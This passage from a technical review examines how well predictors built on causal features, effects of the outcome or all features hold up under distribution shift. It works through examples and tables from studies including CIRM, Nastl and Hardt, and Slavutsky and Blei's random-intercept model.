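In the running example, suppose the training environments shift only P. The data then fit the true model, but they fit equally well a model with hidden confounding in which C causes Y with a coefficient of 1. If C shifts by s in the test environment, Y does not change under the true model but moves by s under the alternative. The shift therefore adds nothing to the risk of the predictor P under the true model and s² under the alternative, and the reverse is true for the predictor C. For the predictor (P + C)/2, the shift adds s²/4 under both models.

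Kostin and colleagues take the worst case over both the shifts and every model that fits the training data. They show that existing robust methods are suboptimal by this measure and derive the best linear predictor. On gene-expression data, the existing methods fell further behind as a larger share of the test data came from unseen environments. Their model excludes interventions on the outcome Y, so it does not cover the hardest case, where Y and all its children can shift and the risk is unbounded even if the model is fully known.

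### Matching the test covariates

An analyst who has unlabelled test cases might look for a predictor whose outputs have the same distribution in the training and test data. Domain-invariant projection is a popular method based on this idea. The simplest version that Chen and Bühlmann analyse minimises the training error among predictors whose average prediction is the same in both datasets.

Chen and Bühlmann compare it with other predictors in three linear examples. The table gives risks in the test environment. In the last two examples, Y has no causes among the covariates, so the causal predictor is always 0.

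| What shifts | Best linear predictor | Causal predictor | Training regression | Domain-invariant projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of Y | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.333 |
| Covariates, with Y as the cause | 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.086 |
| Y and its effects | 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 4.066 |

In the first example, the average of Y moves from 2 to −2 because its causes have moved. Domain-invariant projection forces the average prediction to stay the same, so it is off by 4 on average. In the second example, Y does not move, so the constraint is appropriate. The method cancels the shift in the covariates by giving a negative weight to one that carries no information about Y but has shifted along with the others.

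In the third example, the average of Y moves from 1 to −1. One of Y's effects, which falls when Y rises, has also shifted by exactly enough to keep its average at 0. Domain-invariant projection uses only this effect because its average is the same in both datasets, so it misses the whole change in Y. The training regression also uses the other effect, which has moved with Y, and has a much lower risk.

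Chen and Bühlmann repair the method using several labelled training environments. Their method, conditional invariant residual matching (CIRM), first applies the conditional invariance penalty, described earlier, and uses the resulting prediction as a stand-in for Y. It then subtracts from each covariate the part that varies with this stand-in and matches the averages of what is left, so a shift in Y no longer distorts the matching.

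For example, suppose Y has variance 2 and no recorded causes, and three effects C₁, C₂ and T each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. One training environment is unshifted, and the others shift C₁ and C₂ in various ways but never Y or T. The test environment shifts Y by 3 and adds a separate shift of −3 to C₁, so the mean of C₁ does not change.

| Method | Covariates that contribute | Risk |
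|---|---|---|
| Domain-invariant projection | C₁ | 9.67 |
| Regression on the unshifted environment | C₁, C₂, T | 1.94 |
| Conditional invariance penalty | T | 1.67 |
| CIRM | C₂, T | 0.76 |
| Unshrunk average of C₂ and T | C₂, T | 0.5 |

The conditional invariance penalty discards every effect that shifted in training. CIRM discards only C₁, because the test data show that C₂ moved by the same amount as T.

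CIRM still shrinks its predictions towards the training mean, so its risk grows with the shift in Y. In the example, a shift of s adds s²/25 to the risk, compared with s² for domain-invariant projection. Removing the shrinkage removes this dependence, as the last row of the table shows and the linear criterion implies. Chen and Bühlmann also describe ways to eliminate the dependence that slightly increase the risk.

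Their guarantees require a linear model in which all covariates are effects of Y and interventions change only averages. The covariate shifts in the training environments must leave at least one combination of covariates unchanged, and the covariate shift in the test environment must be a combination of those in training. Even then, the unchanged combination of covariates may carry no information about Y, in which case the invisible change is possible again.

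The requirement on the test environment is the hardest to check. If the laboratory in the example also recalibrates the blood test T so that it reads 3 points lower, the averages of C₁ and T do not change while Y rises by 3. CIRM then wrongly attributes the shift in C₂ to an intervention on C₂ and discards it, although C₂ is the only effect whose equation has not changed. Its risk rises to 9.4, and nothing in the training data or the unlabelled test data shows the error.

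## Evidence from real data

Du and Xiang's tests on COVID-19 data and Shen and colleagues' tests of DRIG on gene and hospital data show how particular methods performed in a few applications. Larger studies examine more generally how often the relationship between covariates and outcome changes in practice, and whether predictors that use effects of the outcome do worse in new places or periods than predictors limited to its causes.

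### How often the relationship changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, object that existing benchmarks focus on changes in P(X). They studied five datasets of about 300,000 to 1.6 million cases each. Three come from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, and are used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, has recently moved or has public health insurance. The other two concern the severity of road accidents and the length of taxi rides. Training in one state, city or year and testing in another gave 169 pairs of distributions.

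To find why accuracy dropped, Liu and colleagues compared a model's errors on cases whose covariates are common in both distributions. If the model makes more errors on these cases in the test data, P(Y | X) has changed. They attribute the rest of the drop to the change in P(X). The table shows the results for seven pairs, which they chose to cover a wide range.

| Task | Training → test | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y \| X) |
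|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly young → mostly old (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

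A change in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of all pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points (the paper's introduction gives 80%). P(Y | X) can also change when the equation for an effect of the outcome changes, so the 87% is not the share of pairs where the outcome's own equation changed. In the running example, the best prediction from P and C rises by 3/2 if the equation for Y shifts by 3, and falls by 3/2 if the equation for C shifts by 3. Both interventions change P(Y | X), but only the first breaks the guarantee for the parent-based predictor. The 87% also excludes pairs with smaller drops, where the relationship may have been more stable.

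Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these changes, and they tested this for income. Their method for locating the changes identified educated people in jobs such as management, law and teaching. They guessed that language mattered, since most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. Adding English proficiency to the covariates cut the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico from about 10 points to about 2. This supports the reply that an apparent change in the outcome's equation is a change in a missing cause. Adding the variable worked because the survey had recorded it and, presumably, because English proficiency varies enough within California for a model to learn its effect. The same variable made no significant difference when they tested on South Dakota, so an analyst has to know which missing cause will matter in the new environment.

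*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a version of the study revised in August 2025, again finds that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common kind. It also finds that methods designed for robustness do no better than ordinary ones, and that the type of model and its tuning matter more than the set of distributions a method guards against. The study now covers eight datasets, but the number of pairs has grown only from 169 to 172, so it is more an extension than an independent replication.

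*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) measures the changes in eight other prediction tasks using mutual information, which is zero if two variables are independent. In seven of the tasks, it estimates the mutual information between outcome and environment, given the covariates, at about 2, which is impossible for a yes-or-no outcome because the maximum is 1 bit. Applying the chain rule for mutual information to the paper's other estimates gives rough corrected values between about 0.02 and 0.42. P(Y | X) therefore probably changes in these tasks, but by much less than the published estimates imply.

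### Comparing causes with all features

The largest test of the second question is *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which compared models trained on different sets of features across 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from the TableShift benchmark (*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*), which also supplied the division into domains. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains are racial groups.

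Nastl and Hardt classified the features using published research, information from government agencies and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Their wider set of "arguably causal" features also includes those that plausibly affect the outcome and those that may both affect it and be affected by it. They called a feature anticausal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue the reverse.

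The diabetes task has 25 features. Four are causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set has 17, including obesity, diet and exercise, which affect the risk of diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. Six are anticausal, such as high blood pressure, heart disease and stroke.

For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, including tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for robustness, and tuned each one without using data from the new domain. Models with all features had the highest accuracy in both the old and new domains in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less than that of the causal models. The causal models had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where they just predicted the majority class.

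Reddy and colleagues trained models on the same three types of feature set, and their results give an idea of how large the differences are. These models were not tuned. Each cell shows average accuracy in the training domains, followed by accuracy in new domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (tree ensemble) | 81.2 / 69.9 | 84.8 / 76.7 | 85.2 / 77.0 |
| Neural network | 80.5 / 69.7 | 81.9 / 73.8 | 83.6 / 73.3 |
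| Group DRO | 80.9 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 73.5 | 78.4 / 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 67.9 / 61.2 | 68.2 / 63.0 | 71.2 / 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 54.4 / 56.6 | 62.3 / 63.5 | 59.7 / 63.1 |

In new domains, the causal set does worst in every row. But the arguably causal set beats the full set for three of the five methods, and XGBoost does almost equally well with either. Most of the causal set's disadvantage therefore comes from using very few features. Only 4 of 23 features count as causal in the income task, and only 5 of 7,491 in the two intensive-care tasks. Nastl and Hardt found that in 7 of the 16 tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the majority class. Comparing the causal sets with equally small sets of non-causal features would separate the effect of causality from the effect of the number of features.

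### The anticausal features

Five tasks have features that Nastl and Hardt consider anticausal. Models that used only these features were no more accurate in the training domains than a constant prediction, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Nastl and Hardt call this astounding, but it has a possible explanation. A feature improves accuracy only if it moves some predicted probabilities past 50%. Suppose that 15% of people are ill and that a symptom occurs in 60% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Someone with the symptom then has a 35% chance of being ill, so the best guess is still "healthy" and the symptom does not improve accuracy. Among people with a risk factor that raises the rate of illness to 40%, the same symptom raises the chance to 67%. Using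 the symptom to predict illness in this group increases accuracy from 60% to 72%.

This is the most direct evidence that including effects of the outcome can help in real new domains. The two failures show that it can also be dangerous, since a predictor built only on effects performed badly in those domains. The study does not establish whether the effects' own equations had changed there, and label shift could also have lowered the accuracy.

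### Causal methods and causal discovery

Eight tasks had enough training domains to test methods designed to find causal or invariant features, such as invariant risk minimisation. None of these methods outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried to find the causes automatically. The method of Peters and colleagues identified causes in only one of six tasks, perhaps because the outcome's equation differed between environments or there was hidden confounding. Another algorithm classified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

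The results may be poor because each method imposes a single kind of invariance, which may be the wrong one for the data. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) uses the data to select among three kinds during training, and it was more accurate than earlier methods on three image datasets. The paper's theory assumes that environments act through hidden confounders and do not directly change how X and Y are related, so it does not cover arbitrary interventions on the outcome.

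### Were the causes really causes?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks in which causal features had done worst relative to all features. The features whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains included many labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task and age in the insurance task. For many features not labelled causal, the relationship changed little or not at all. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some features or missed confounders, so the results do not test the theory under its own assumptions.

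A third possibility is that the outcome's own equation differs between domains. Reddy and colleagues point out that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps. Income can therefore be a cause of receiving them in every state but have a different effect in each. Even a perfect list of causes would then not give a stable predictor.

To show when causal features do better, Machlanski and colleagues simulate data from the equation

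Y = aX + s bᵀR + noise,

where s is 1 in training and −1 in testing. A predictor that uses only X beats one that also uses R. They call the features R non-causal, but if this equation generates Y, then R is a cause of Y and the test environment intervenes on its coefficients. The simulation therefore shows the benefit of leaving out features whose relationship with the outcome reverses, whether or not they are causes.

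Nastl and Hardt accept that they probably misclassified some features. To check whether their findings depended on any single classification, they dropped each causal feature in turn and added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random sets of features per task. The only sets that clearly beat the full set were in the task of predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests. That skill almost certainly affects the outcome, and a change in its effect could explain the result, since in the running example a constant beats P when the coefficient on exposure reverses. The study doesn't show whether the skill's effect changed.

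These checks address individual mistakes but not causes missing from the data. Nastl and Hardt reply that they do not dispute the theory, only how realistic its assumptions are. Missing causes matter to someone choosing a predictor, because a guarantee that requires all the causes offers little protection in a dataset that lacks some.

### Why extra features might help

Reddy and colleagues attribute the advantage of using all features to hidden confounders that differ between environments. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can then help because it carries information about an unrecorded cause. Suppose, as before, that Y = P + S + remainder, where S is unrecorded and both S and the remainder have variance 1/2. Suppose also that W is recorded and equals S plus independent noise of variance 1/2. Regressing Y on P and W in the training data gives the predictor P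 + W/2, with a risk of 3/4. If S increases by 3, the risk of this predictor rises to 3, compared with 10 for P alone. The predictor P + W has a risk of 1 before and after the change.

Reddy and colleagues also try to prove that a predictor should learn a different relationship for each environment. The proof covers a special case, because it combines two inequalities that can both hold only if they are equalities. Their simulation better supports using such variables, because adding them reduces the error.

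Nastl and Hardt offer another explanation. They argue that if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others, so the analyst should approximate it using all features. This is true if the weights depend only on the covariates, because P(Y | X) then stays the same, but it can fail if the weights depend on the outcome. In the earlier medical test example, the best rule follows the test when half the people are ill but ignores it when only 1% are. The findings of Liu and colleagues also make a fixed P(Y | X) doubtful when accuracy drops sharply.

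Later studies have given mixed results. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) proposes a model that uses only direct causes. When the researchers trained on patients aged up to 75 and tested on older ones, a version with all variables did even better. *CAFE* (2026) uses approximate causal structure to guide how new features are constructed. On census data from other states and a later year, its models kept 91% to 95% of their original performance. In two of the three tests, a competing method based on correlations did worse than the raw features. This suggests that causal information can be useful, but the study compared ways of constructing features and did not test whether using only causes works better than using all features.

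### Observed shifts and worst cases

Machlanski and colleagues point out that the domains in these studies may not have changed enough for causal predictors to do better. In the running example, the regression (P + C)/2 does worse than P only when the equation for C shifts by more than about 1.4, or 0.8 standard deviations of C. Nastl and Hardt agree that causal features predict better only under strong shifts, and found the same in simulations. They reply that those who recommend causal methods should provide real datasets in which the methods succeed, and they name two hospital prediction problems as candidates.

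Sixteen tasks can show that a method usually works but provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the tasks were independent random draws from all possible applications, finding no reversal in any of them would be compatible, at the 95% level, with reversals in up to 17% of applications. Suppose C normally stays as it was in training but occasionally shifts by 10. The regression's risk is then usually 0.5 but sometimes 25.5, while the risk of P is always 1. The regression has lower average risk only if the shift occurs less than 2% of the time, and ruling out a higher rate would take about 150 independent tasks with no such shift. Rare failures matter less for classification accuracy because the error rate cannot exceed 100%.

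A worst-case guarantee covers every distribution in a class, so good results in observed domains can't establish one. These results also don't refute the minimax theorem for direct causes, because the domains may not meet its conditions or include its worst case. But a bad result in a single domain gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of any class that contains that domain. In the table from Reddy and colleagues, XGBoost with causal features loses 11 points of accuracy in new domains, so an analyst who wants protection against changes like these can't assume that the available causes provide it.

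### When the environment acts on the outcome

Slavutsky and Blei start from the case that the theory of direct causes excludes, in which the environment directly affects the outcome. They assume that each environment e has its own intercept γ_e, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. For a yes-or-no outcome, one version of the model is

log-odds of Y = βᵀf(X) + γ_e,

where f is a neural network shared by all environments. During training, the intercept accounts for general differences between environments, so the network doesn't have to explain them with whichever features happen to differ too. The intercept of a new environment is unknown, so the method averages over its possible values. For a yes-or-no prediction, this amounts to setting it to zero.

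The experiments compared the random-intercept model with standard training and three methods that seek invariance. In one experiment, the label depended on both a handwritten digit and its colour, and the effect of colour reversed in some test environments. This reversal is an intervention on a coefficient in the outcome's equation. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy. It also had the highest accuracy in detecting tumours in tissue images from new hospitals. The following accuracies are for four laboratory tests of whether a molecule is active, where each environment was a group of molecules with the same core structure.

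| Laboratory test | Standard training | Best invariance method | Random-intercept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBA-588342 | 81.0% | 88.4% | 90.8% |
| PCBA-686979 | 79.0% | 73.2% | 82.8% |
| PCBA-504332 | 64.9% | 72.8% | 86.6% |
| PCBA-686978 | 65.4% | 72.7% | 77.1% |

The random-intercept model beats the best invariance method by 2.4 to 13.8 percentage points, but these margins may overstate what it learned. Its accuracy hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.000 in two of the tests, while the other methods' results varied widely. A model that almost always predicted the more common class would show this stability. If the random-intercept model did so, predicting a constant probability equal to the share of active molecules would have given a lower logarithmic loss in all four tests, but the comparison does not include this baseline.

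Slavutsky and Blei aim for low average risk over environments like those in training, and state that they do not seek protection against the worst case. In the running example, suppose each environment shifts the equation for Y by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 9, and the analyst has many environments with many cases each. The best prediction within an environment is (P + C)/2 plus half the shift. In the random-intercept model, half the shift is the intercept, which is set to zero for a new environment, so the prediction there is (P + C)/2.

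| Predictor | Average risk | Risk after a shift of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 101 |
| Random-intercept model, (P + C)/2 | 2.75 | 25.5 |
| Regression on the pooled data, (P + 10C)/11 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The random-intercept model does poorly here even on average, because it assumes that the covariates are independent of the intercept. C violates this assumption because it contains the shift, and the pooled regression uses C to estimate that shift. If the analyst observed only P, the assumption would hold, and the model would return P, the best predictor on average. Violating the assumption does not always raise the average risk this much. In one of Slavutsky and Blei's simulations, both covariates depended on the environment, and the model still came close to the lowest possible average risk.
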